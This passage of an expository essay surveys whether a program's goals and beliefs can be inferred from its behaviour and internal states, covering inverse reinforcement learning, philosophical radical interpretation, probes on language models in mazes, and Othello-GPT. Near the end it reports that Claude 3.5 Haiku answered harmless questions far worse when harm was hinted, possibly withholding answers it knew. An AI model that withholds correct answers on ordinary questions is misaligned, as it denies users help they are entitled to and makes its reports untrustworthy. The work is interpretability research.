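Before this theorem, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had shown how to infer preferences and biases together, given a list of possible biases. The main bias on the list was hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome $d$ days away by $1+kd$. With $k=1$, a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, which counts for only 55. But the same person prefers 110 dollars in 31 days (3.44) to 100 dollars in 30 days (3.23), so their preference reverses as the dates approach.

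In an example from Evans and colleagues, a character sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Someone who foresaw the temptation would have taken a longer route to avoid the shop. The researchers gave their model three episodes, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the character preferring the café. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred that the character preferred doughnuts and treated the visit to the café as noise. The researchers also showed similar walks to 120 people who had already seen evidence that the character liked the café. These people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.

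The figure of 0.59 depends on the list of planners, all of which try to obtain what the character values rather than avoid it. The list therefore contains the normative assumption. Agreement with human judges shows that people share this assumption, but it cannot show that the assumption is true, because the character is fictional.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without a list. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, using simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids. Some of the demonstrators were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, but each planned in the same way across tasks. That consistency alone does not exclude the twin with the opposite reward, so they added one of two further assumptions. Either the observer knew the true reward in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, or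 the network started out as a nearly optimal planner and then adjusted to the demonstrations. They scored each method by the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would earn if it pursued the inferred reward.

| Treatment of the demonstrator's planner | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
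| Learned with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned with the rewards, without that start | 2.6% |

The network in the last row learned almost nothing useful about the rewards, but it predicted actions better than the others. On new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72 per cent of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the network that started near optimal. Its score of 2.6 per cent was identical for all twelve kinds of demonstrator, as one would expect if the planner had learned to ignore the reward, like the indifferent planner in the theorem. Predicting actions well is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the right goal.

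Learning the planner also reduced performance when the demonstrator was optimal. An exact planning algorithm recovered a reward worth 98 per cent of the maximum, while the two successful learned planners reached 86 to 89 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a method would need to combine learning from data with knowledge of particular human biases.

Later work has mostly followed that advice. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example where a known bias makes inference easier. A rational agent avoids a hole whichever of two rewards beyond it is larger, while an over-optimistic agent risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals its preference. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models how limits on attention affect people's plans. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks a demonstrator to attend to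 features that earlier demonstrations may have neglected, and then assumes greater rationality about those features. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the assumed rationality of human feedback from one response to the next, so that feedback from people who avoided a bias is not discounted just because the question was likely to provoke it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still learning, whereas most earlier methods assumed a fixed policy. Each of these methods replaces one assumption about the planner with a more realistic one, but they all still depend on such assumptions.

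### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No realistic model of a human planner will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider an observer who assumes one planner when the behaviour comes from another. The observer finds a reward that would produce the behaviour under the assumed planner. Skalse and Abate ask whether this reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one.

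If the observer assumes that the program is optimal, any error in that assumption can make the inferred reward wrong. Assuming noisy rationality is much safer. The inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the program takes the best actions more often than the others, even if the frequencies don't follow the exponential formula. To rank *all* policies correctly, the observer must have the formula right but may be wrong about $\beta$. For the larder heater that stays off 73 per cent of the time, assuming $\beta = 2$ instead of 1 halves the inferred gap between cold and warm, but the inferred reward is still higher for cold. This holds only for positive $\beta$. With $\beta = -1$, the same behaviour implies a higher reward for warmth, which is again the reward of the opposite twin.

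None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, however small the error in either, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can be 0.5 or more. On this scale, 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 is typical of two unrelated rewards. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that small errors would lead to an inferred reward similar to the true one.

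Suppose a program can go straight to its destination or stop at a shop on the way, and the observer assumes a discount of 0.9 when the real one is 0.89. Suppose also that the program's reward includes an extra 900 for entering the shop and a loss of 1,000 for leaving it. At a discount of 0.9, the discounted loss is exactly 900, which cancels the gain, so the observer cannot tell whether the reward includes these two amounts. At 0.89, the discounted loss is only 890, so the two amounts make stopping worth 10 more, which could easily outweigh the rest of the program's reward.

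Skalse and Abate illustrate errors about the environment with a slippery grid, where a program that tries to move right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward could give 1 for any rightward move, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any leftward one. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. On the slippery grid, trying to move right earns 1 on average under both rewards. If the floor isn't slippery, going right is better under the first reward and going left is better under the second.

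Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as misleading. Suppose a noisily rational larder heater with $\beta = 1$ values cold at 5.004 and warm at 5. It stays off 50.1 per cent of the time. With the two values swapped, it would stay off 49.9 per cent of the time, and telling the two heaters apart with confidence would take about a million readings. They rank all policies in opposite orders, so the distance between their rewards is 1. Optimising the wrong reward would therefore produce the worst policy instead of the best, but the loss would be small because the values of cold and warm differ by only 0.004.

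Skalse and Abate note that their definition concerns the worst case, so one badly behaved pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail. Ruling out unlikely rewards in advance can remove such pairs. For example, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the observer must then be sure that the true reward has not been ruled out.

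Simulations by Shah and colleagues, which allowed rewards only on squares, suggest that some wrong assumptions about a demonstrator do little harm in practice. With an exact planning algorithm, an observer who wrongly assumed that temptation-prone demonstrators were optimal still recovered a reward worth 96 per cent of the maximum. Shah and colleagues suspect that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals most of what matters, whatever route it takes. But when the demonstrators were noisily rational, an observer who made the same assumption recovered less than 9 per cent of the maximum.

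## When the program's beliefs are unknown too

An observer may be unable to determine a program's goal even if the program is perfectly rational. The program's behavior depends on both its beliefs and its goal, so different combinations of the two can explain the same behavior.

Suppose a program buys betting tickets, each of which pays $x$ pounds if it rains tomorrow and $y$ pounds if it stays dry. One observer thinks that the program gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values a pound at 1 unit of utility in either weather. A second observer thinks that it gives rain a probability of 0.8 and values a pound at 0.625 units if it rains and 2.5 if it is dry. The value of a ticket is then

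$$0.5x + 0.5y \quad\text{or}\quad 0.8(0.625x) + 0.2(2.5y) = 0.5x + 0.5y$$

The two observers predict the same choice between any two tickets. In general, choices of this kind depend only on the product of a state's probability $p(s)$ and the utility $u(s,x)$ of an outcome in that state. Any other probabilities $q(s)$ that are positive in the same states give the same products when paired with the utility function $u(s,x)\,p(s)/q(s)$.

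We also can't tell the two descriptions apart by watching the program learn. Suppose it sees dark clouds, which are three times as likely before rain as before a dry day. Its probability of rain rises to 0.75 under the first description and to about 0.92 under the second. Under both, a pound paid if it rains is now worth three times as much to the program as a pound paid if it stays dry.

### What counts as a constant prize

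A theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 seems to rule out the second observer's description, but does not. It shows that if someone's preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, then exactly one set of probabilities represents them, together with a utility function that is unique apart from its scale and zero point. (An act here is anything that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, as a ticket does.) But the theorem covers only utility functions that give an outcome the same value in every state, and the second observer's function does not. The program's choices provide no evidence against that function.

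Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) showed that the unique probability depends on which outcomes one treats as having constant value. Their example uses two currencies whose exchange rate varies with the state. In the betting case, suppose there are also tokens worth £1.60 if it rains and £0.40 if it is dry. An observer who assumes that a pound always has the same value to the program will infer a probability of 0.5 for rain. An observer who assumes that a token always has the same value will infer 0.8, because the program would pay four times as much for a token delivered only if it rains as for one delivered only if it is dry. This second observer takes a pound to be worth 0.625 tokens to the program if it rains and 2.5 if it is dry.

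Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, obtain probabilities and utilities together without assuming constant prizes. They also use the choices a person would make under a hypothetical probability distribution, and require the person's actual preferences to be consistent with these. If the program took the chance of rain to be one half, the first description implies that it would be indifferent between a pound in the rain and a pound in the dry, and the second implies that it would value the dry pound four times as highly. The test works only if the program adopts the stated probability, so the observer still has to assume something about its beliefs.

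The same trade-off allows the everyday description of the two-reading heating controller to fit. If the controller has correct beliefs about the heater, only a constant reward on readings fits its policy. But if it believes that following its rule always leads to a warm reading and that breaking the rule always leads to a cold one, its policy is uniquely optimal for the warmth goal. If we swap "warm" and "cold" in that belief, the policy is uniquely optimal for keeping a larder cold. For this reason, McGregor and colleagues attribute the goal and the believed environment together, and many such pairs usually fit. Both beliefs conflict with the controller's own readings, which alternate. An observer who assumes that a program's beliefs match its experience can reject them, but that is a substantial assumption about a device with no memory.

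### Radical interpretation

Philosophers met this problem in the study of language. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language from the speakers' behaviour alone, and argued that two translation manuals could fit all the behaviour and still disagree. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the conclusion is that there is never a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

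Donald Davidson widened the task from translating people to interpreting them, which means working out their beliefs along with their meanings. Here too, different combinations can explain the same speech. A man who says "it is raining" on dry days may be wrong about the weather, or he may use the words to mean something else. Davidson's principle of charity favours the interpretation that makes him, by the interpreter's own standards, consistent, mostly right and in favour of good things.

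Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, puts the question in its most general form. Take all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including how he would behave in other circumstances, and solve for his beliefs, desires and meanings. David Lewis is not asking how anyone could discover these in practice. He wants to know how far the physical facts settle them. He proposes six constraints, four of which concern Karl's language. The other two could apply to a program:

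- *Rationalization*: what Karl does should have the highest expected utility, given the beliefs and desires attributed to him.
- *Charity*: Karl's beliefs should be roughly those that our own way of learning would produce from his evidence, and his desires should come from basic values roughly like ours.

This version of charity allows Karl to be wrong where his evidence would have misled us too. Its second half, about values, is hard to apply to software. Karl's human upbringing gives us some reason to expect him to share human values, but an auditor who assumed the same of a program would be assuming much of what the audit was supposed to check.

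Lewis accepts that indeterminacy can arise when no interpretation satisfies every constraint and there are several reasonable compromises. The confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example. But he refuses to accept that two different interpretations could both satisfy all the constraints. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that some constraints were still missing. He calls this a credo, and it commits him to keep looking for constraints without showing that enough of them exist.

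By 1983, David Lewis had argued that the constraints of rational choice and learning were not enough to determine what someone believes and wants. *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott 2021) reconstructs his argument with a numerical example. Suppose Karl can never tell three possibilities apart with his senses, and nothing he can do would select one of them over the others.

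| Possibility | Probability, first reading | Value, first reading | Probability, second reading | Value, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

On both readings, the three possibilities have a total probability of 0.6 and a probability-weighted average value of 7. Karl will therefore make the same choices on either reading, whatever evidence he receives. But on the first reading he thinks the third possibility is the most likely and would like it best, while on the second he is certain that it is false and would like it least.

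Lewis's remedy, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), was to count some contents as more eligible than others. He argued that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. "Green" is more natural than "green if examined before the year 2100 and otherwise blue", so when both fit, we should attribute beliefs about green things. Elliott notes that Lewis did not specify such constraints in much detail and gave little argument that they would rule out enough alternatives. These constraints also play the same role as the programming language in measures of description length, where different languages can favour different goals.

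Elliott thinks these constraints are still needed despite Savage's theorem. The theorem starts from a complete ranking of acts, but a choice shows only which of the available options Karl liked best. To fill in the ranking, an interpreter would need to know what he would choose from every other set of options. But his options depend partly on what he believes he can do, so offering him new ones may change the beliefs the interpreter is trying to identify. Hattiangadi and Stefansson also argue that existing theorems of this kind cannot show that radical interpretation is possible.

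### Brown, Jones and Ella

Lewis's two readings of Karl predict exactly the same behaviour, but *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) describes rival interpretations that make different predictions and still do equally well. Dennett begins with a grid of 900 dots that shows five black bars partly obscured by random specks. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot. "Five bars, with these exceptions" is shorter as long as there are not too many exceptions. Two descriptions could both pass this test and disagree about which dots are noise.

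He then imagines that Brown and Jones attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman, Ella. Both expect to be wrong sometimes. Suppose each correctly predicts 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and they are never wrong about the same one. They will agree on 80 decisions and disagree on 20, and each will be right about 10 of those 20. If nothing indicates in advance who will be right, neither can use the other's successes to improve. The disagreements might be over whether Ella orders steak or lobster, or over a matter of life and death. Dennett holds that there may be no further fact about which interpretation describes her real beliefs.

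Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. That comparison works for a reward function and the same function multiplied by two. Dennett thinks it fails for Brown and Jones, because they would bet differently on what Ella will do next.

Realists such as Jerry Fodor reject the conclusion. They hold that beliefs are structures in the head. Dennett compares having a belief, so understood, to being infected with a particular virus. Observers may make good guesses from the symptoms, but their guesses don't determine whether the infection is there. On this view at most one of Brown and Jones is right about the beliefs they dispute, and their equal scores show only that they need better evidence. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?*, add that Dennett needs to explain why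 talk of beliefs and desires is indispensable if there are none for it to refer to.

Dennett answers that someone who examined Ella closely enough just before a decision could tell which prediction was about to fail. But that person would have stopped interpreting her and started studying her as a mechanism, at a level of detail that both interpreters had chosen to ignore. This shows that the situation he describes is coherent, though not that it is common, and Dennett grants that in many cases one interpretation will eventually handle new evidence better. For anyone relying on a program, the 20 decisions matter more than the philosophical dispute, because two interpretations with equal overall scores are not interchangeable if they differ on dangerous cases.

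### A known goal and an unknown world model

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much uncertainty remains when the observer knows the program's goal but not its beliefs. They assume that the program maximises a known utility, between 0 and 1, according to a causal world model that the observer cannot see. They also assume that the program is *grounded*, meaning that for each action it could take, its model assigns the correct probabilities to everything that would follow in the training environment. The observer knows these probabilities too, and wants to predict what the program will do after the environment changes.

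In their example, a medical program chooses between two treatments so that as many patients as possible recover. Some patients already have a particular blood pressure, here called the target level. There are five equally common kinds of patient, but neither the program nor the observer can tell which kind a given patient is.

| Kind | Blood pressure at target | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
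|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

In this setting the program should prefer treatment 1, which works for 60 per cent of patients, while treatment 0 works for 40 per cent. Suppose a hospital wants to use the program for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the target. Nothing changes for kinds 1 and 4. For the other three kinds, the training data contain no information about how either treatment would work at that blood pressure.

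The program's world model might fit the training data perfectly and imply that treatment 1 would now work for everyone except kind 2, and treatment 0 only for kind 4. The program would then expect recovery rates of 80 per cent with treatment 1 and 20 per cent with treatment 0, and choose treatment 1. Another model that also fits the training data perfectly implies that treatment 0 would work for everyone except kind 1, and treatment 1 only for kinds 1 and 4. With that model, the program would expect recovery rates of 80 per cent with treatment 0 and 40 per cent with treatment 1, and choose treatment 0.

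Bellot and colleagues work out the full range of possibilities. Treatment 1 is certain to work for kinds 1 and 4, who make up 0.4 of the patients. Treatment 0 is certain to work for kind 4, or 0.2. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all the other patients and treatment 0 works for them, so its advantage is

$$0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4$$

Treatment 0's advantage is at worst $0.2 - (0.4 + 0.6) = -0.8$. The program may therefore believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

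The general condition follows the same reasoning. Suppose the change fixes some variables at the value $z$, and the program has no other information about the case. Write $P_d(z)$ for the probability of that value in training when the program takes action $d$, and $\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z]$ for the average utility in those cases. The observer can rule out an action $d^*$ exactly when some other action $d$ satisfies

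$$\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z]\,P_d(z) \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

The left side is calculated with $d$ scoring zero on cases outside the training data, and the right side with $d^*$ getting the maximum score on them. If the inequality fails for every $d$, then for any particular rival there is a world model that fits the data and makes $d^*$ at least as good as that rival.

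When the actions do not affect $z$, as in the medical example, this condition can hold only if $z$ occurred in more than half of the training cases. Otherwise the unseen cases could outweigh even a perfect record in the others. Only 40 per cent of the patients had the target blood pressure, so no results could have ruled out either treatment. If the figure had been 80 per cent, with the same recovery rates among those patients (100 per cent with treatment 1 and 50 per cent with treatment 0), the left side would be 0.8 and the right side 0.6. The observer could then be sure the program would not choose treatment 0.

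Weaker assumptions lead to a weaker result. The next table shows the lowest advantage the program might attribute to each treatment once everyone takes the second drug.

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Known utility, exact grounding | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs within 0.1 of the training probabilities | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| When a patient recovers, the program's own measure agrees at least 90 per cent of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
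| Nothing about how the program's measure relates to recovery | −1 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues estimated the second row by random sampling. The third row covers a program that has learned its own version of the goal, so neither its utility nor its world model is fully known. The result in the last row is no better than having no data. The same is true if the program learns that something in the environment has changed but not how, because an observer then can't rule out any action, whatever the training data.

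Some questions about motive also cannot be answered from behaviour at all. Suppose we say that a program intends to be fair if it believes that a patient's outcome would have been the same had the patient belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that this belief is compatible with any behaviour, so no record of a program's decisions could show that it intends to be unfair in this sense.

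### Giving the program many goals

A more optimistic result comes from some of the same researchers. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study programs that accept a goal as part of their input, such as "reach this state and then that one". The environment has finitely many states, the program can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Suppose that for every goal with up to $n$ steps, the program succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy. Its policy then determines the probability $P$ of every transition to within

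$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a transition has a probability of 0.9, a program that is optimal for goals of up to 101 steps reveals that probability to within about 0.04. A program that succeeds half as often as the best policy still reveals it to within 0.06.

The method is to give the program either-or goals and observe which half it pursues. Suppose a heater sometimes fails to warm a room. The observer asks the program to try the heater ten times, and to signal with its first action whether it is aiming for more than $k$ warm readings or for at most $k$. An optimal program picks the more likely outcome. If it aims for more than 8 but not for more than 9, the heater must work between about 84 and 93 per cent of the time. More trials would narrow the range.

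Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on programs trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The programs failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. Even so, the average error in the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the length of the goals the programs had learned to handle. If a program is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, however, its policy sets no limit on any individual transition probability.

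Savage's theorem fits beliefs to a program's choices, but those beliefs need not match the real environment. Richens and colleagues recover the real transition probabilities because they assume that the program succeeds. If they assume instead that it does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs, they can recover those beliefs, whether right or wrong.

An observer can work out a program's beliefs from its choices if the program competently pursues each of many goals that the observer picks, because the observer then knows the goal behind every choice. Amin and Singh did the reverse, varying a known environment to find an unknown reward. The betting program's probability of rain was ambiguous because the observer knew neither the program's beliefs nor its goal.

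Even seeing the program pursue many goals would not reveal which world model it has in the medical example. The two models agree about all the treatments' effects in the original setting, so the program would make the same choices there with either model, whatever its goal. The method of Richens and colleagues recovers the effects of a program's own actions, which Bellot and colleagues assume the program already knows. It would distinguish the two models only if one of the program's actions were to set a patient's blood pressure. Richens and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: when two features of a state vary together, a program can be optimal for every goal without knowing which feature causes the other. It needs that knowledge only to cope with changes from outside.

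The observer must also be right that the program adopts the goals it receives. Suppose a program values success on rainy days four times as much as success on dry ones, whatever its instructions, and assigns equal probability to rain and dry weather. When it must choose between succeeding if it rains and succeeding if it stays dry, it will make the same choices as an obedient program that gives rain a probability of 0.8. It will succeed less often than it could, but only an observer who knows how often it rains can tell.

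## What a program's internal states add

A program can behave exactly like a planner without planning anything. The philosopher Ned Block made this point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an imaginary machine that passes for a person in an hour's typed conversation. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length in advance. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block thought the machine showed only its programmers' intelligence and had none of its own.

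Block was writing about intelligence, but the robot in the 10,000-cell maze raises the same issue about goals. One version stores a map and a target cell, then computes the shortest path. Another stores a table with the right move for every cell. Both versions have the same policy, so every goal that fits one also fits the other.

The first robot stores the number of its target cell, and changing that number sends it to a new cell from anywhere in the maze. The second robot stores a table of moves. Changing one entry changes its move in only one cell, so redirecting it would mean rewriting much of the table. Whether the second robot therefore lacks a goal depends on what a goal is. Dennett would treat the robots alike because they are equally predictable, while a realist like Fodor would find an obvious candidate for a desire only in the first. Whichever view is right, the difference matters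 to anyone who needs to predict the effect of a fault, an edit or further training.

Tables soon become too large to build. A table for a controller that responds to its last hundred readings, each cold or warm, would need $2^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{30}$. Sensible behaviour is therefore evidence against a pure table when it covers a huge range of inputs, but not when it covers only a short list. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned modular addition, as when 9 plus 5 makes 2 on a clock face. At first the network memorised its training examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 rounds of training it had learned a general method, which places the numbers on a circle and adds them there, and it then lost what it had memorised. A test on the training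 examples alone would have given a perfect score both before and after the change.

### Beliefs that fit a machine's states

The engineer could redirect the first robot because whoever wrote the program knew which number was the target. When nobody has chosen what a program's internal states stand for, an observer has to interpret them. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines when such an interpretation is consistent.

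Their machine has a set of internal states and moves from one to another when it receives an input. An interpretation assigns to each state $y$ a belief $\psi(h \mid y)$, which is a probability for each possible value $h$ of something hidden from the machine. It also includes a model of how the hidden thing produces inputs. If the hidden thing never changes, and the model gives input $s$ a probability $\phi(s \mid h)$, then whenever $s$ takes the machine from state $y$ to state $y'$, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule requires:

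$$\psi(h \mid y') = \frac{\phi(s \mid h)\,\psi(h \mid y)}{\sum_{k}\phi(s \mid k)\,\psi(k \mid y)}$$

One of their examples is a machine that stores only the difference $d$ between the number of heads and the number of tails it has received. They interpret it as working out which of two biases a coin has. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability either $p$ or $1-p$, and that $d=0$ stands for an even chance of each. Bayes' rule then gives odds of

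$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{d}$$

in favour of $p$. If $p$ is two thirds, the state $d=3$ means odds of 8 to 1, or 89 per cent confidence that the coin favours heads. If $p$ is 0.9, the same state means odds of 729 to 1, or 99.9 per cent. Both interpretations are consistent at every step, and nothing in the machine's workings favours either.

Consistency does exclude some interpretations. For example, the machine cannot be working out whether the coin is fair or lands heads nine times in ten. One head and one tail return it to its starting state, even though they are evidence for the fair coin, because that sequence has a probability of 0.25 with the fair coin and 0.09 with the other.

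Virgo and colleagues make consistency depend only on the machine's internal workings, so its beliefs about a coin can be consistent but wrong, even if its inputs don't come from a coin. They accept that internal workings can't determine which of several consistent interpretations is correct, but leave open that a wider context might, for instance if a designer intended one of them or evolution selected for it. According to *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), the choice of interpretation "belongs to the observer and not to the system itself".

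Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the program cannot see the state of the environment directly and has to act on its beliefs about it. A machine counts as solving one if its states consistently represent beliefs about the hidden state, and if its output $\omega(m)$ in each machine state $m$ is the best action given the belief attached to that state:

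$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$$

To show that such machines exist, they built one from a decision problem with a known solution. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as a probability, and its output switches when that number reaches 0.1188. The hidden state and the reward are part of the interpretation and don't have to exist physically. The machine never observes the reward.

The definition still allows more than one goal for the two-reading controller. Its only internal state is its latest reading, which we can interpret as certainty about the room's present state. As before, its policy is optimal for the warmth goal under one belief about what its actions do, and optimal for keeping a larder cold under the opposite belief. If each belief gives the other outcome a one-in-ten chance, neither reading is ever ruled out, and the controller's states change exactly as Bayes' rule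 requires. Both interpretations therefore meet the definition, as does an interpretation with any other reward that makes the same actions optimal.

We can still learn things about a program's beliefs from its internal states that we cannot learn from its behaviour. The controller stores only its latest reading, so it cannot be growing steadily more confident that winter has come. A second controller that also kept a tally of cold readings, but never used it, would behave identically, yet its internal states could represent that growing confidence.

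### A language model in a maze

A language model has far more internal state than a coin counter, and nobody designed what most of that state represents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues compared what a model did with what they could decode from its internal states. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a grid and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The grids were 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The researchers used ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

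On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of moves were optimal, meaning they lay on a shortest path, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. All moves were optimal on open floors, but only 67 per cent were in the densest mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so a bias towards one direction cannot explain the results.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key to some of the grids.

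| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Optimal moves | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| There is no door, so the key is useless | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | 74.3% | n/a |

Where the key was useless and off the route, 75 per cent of the model's non-optimal moves went towards it. That is a share of a small number, since about 97 per cent of moves were optimal, and a stray move can bring the model closer to a key by chance. Still, picking up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs is hard to square with a goal of simply reaching the square by the shortest path. With two equally short routes, collecting the key costs nothing, and a model that wanted only to reach the goal and one that also liked keys could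 both behave optimally. (The lower success rate in the third row amounts to about four runs in a hundred, which could be chance.)

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the instruction to reach the goal competes with an association from training between keys and progress in games. But the detours would also be explained by a mistaken belief that a key was needed, which the model may have formed because the prompt explained the symbols for keys and doors. Their internal measurements cannot distinguish a preference for keys from a false belief about them, because they trained their classifiers to find walls, open floor, the goal and the model's own position, but not keys.

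These classifiers, called probes, are small networks that learn to predict some fact from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. One probe used activations from just before the model began its written reasoning to predict what was on each square. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for a simpler, linear probe on grids where the first did best. The first probe tended to label several squares around the goal as the goal, and it was poor at identifying walls. Even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the goal and the model were less than two squares off on average.

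After the model had written out its reasoning, the map was harder to recover from its activations, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 per cent, but the next move was easier to recover. A probe that predicted ten moves at once got the first one right 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent after it. Activations from before the reasoning were more informative about sequences of five moves or more, though the probe got only 7.3 per cent of five-move sequences entirely right. Random guessing would get 0.1 per cent, but repeating one direction would probably do better. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations represent from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

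They also used the decoded map to ask whether the model's mistakes were sensible given its beliefs. If the model misplaces the goal, a move can be wrong on the real grid but right on the model's version of it. On average, 82.5 per cent of all moves, and 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures may come from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

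That conclusion is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. Where two of the four directions lead closer to the goal, a random move has an even chance of being optimal. About 87 per cent of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid accounted for the model's behaviour better than its supposed beliefs did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having reduced a blurred map to one position for the goal and one for the model. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for the moves better than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also gives each move more chances to count as optimal.

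Finding the goal square in the activations does not show that the model is trying to reach it. The prompt marks that square, and a program trying to avoid it would also have to keep track of it. The experiments also do not show that the decoded map guides the moves. To test this, the researchers used activation patching, replacing some of the model's activations with ones from a run in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked did not change the moves. They changed only when the researchers replaced every layer at once, either where the model had processed the grid or just before its answer. This does not single out the map, because replacing everything the model has computed from a grid is much like showing it another grid.

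### Editing what a probe finds

Researchers have had more success with Othello-GPT, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss at length. Li and colleagues trained this language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. Using a probe, they could read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the probe might have computed the position from traces of the moves, even if the model did not. To test this, they edited the activations so that the probe would show a different piece on a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

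The edit is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the board, although later work suggests that it also relies on a collection of rules of thumb. The edit does not show that the model has the goal of winning. The model was trained to continue lists of moves, and keeping track of the pieces would help it do that whether or not it had that goal.

Editing internal states can also help to choose between explanations of the same answers. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues report preliminary work on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. They traced the drop to features associated with harm and refusal, which together turned the model's attention away from the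 correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

So the model still had the knowledge it needed when it answered wrongly. There are at least two possible explanations. It may have withheld the right answer to prevent harm, or the threatening sentence may have kept it from identifying that answer. In the terms used for irrational agents, the first explanation concerns the model's reward and the second concerns its planner. We can know which feature to suppress without knowing which explanation is correct.

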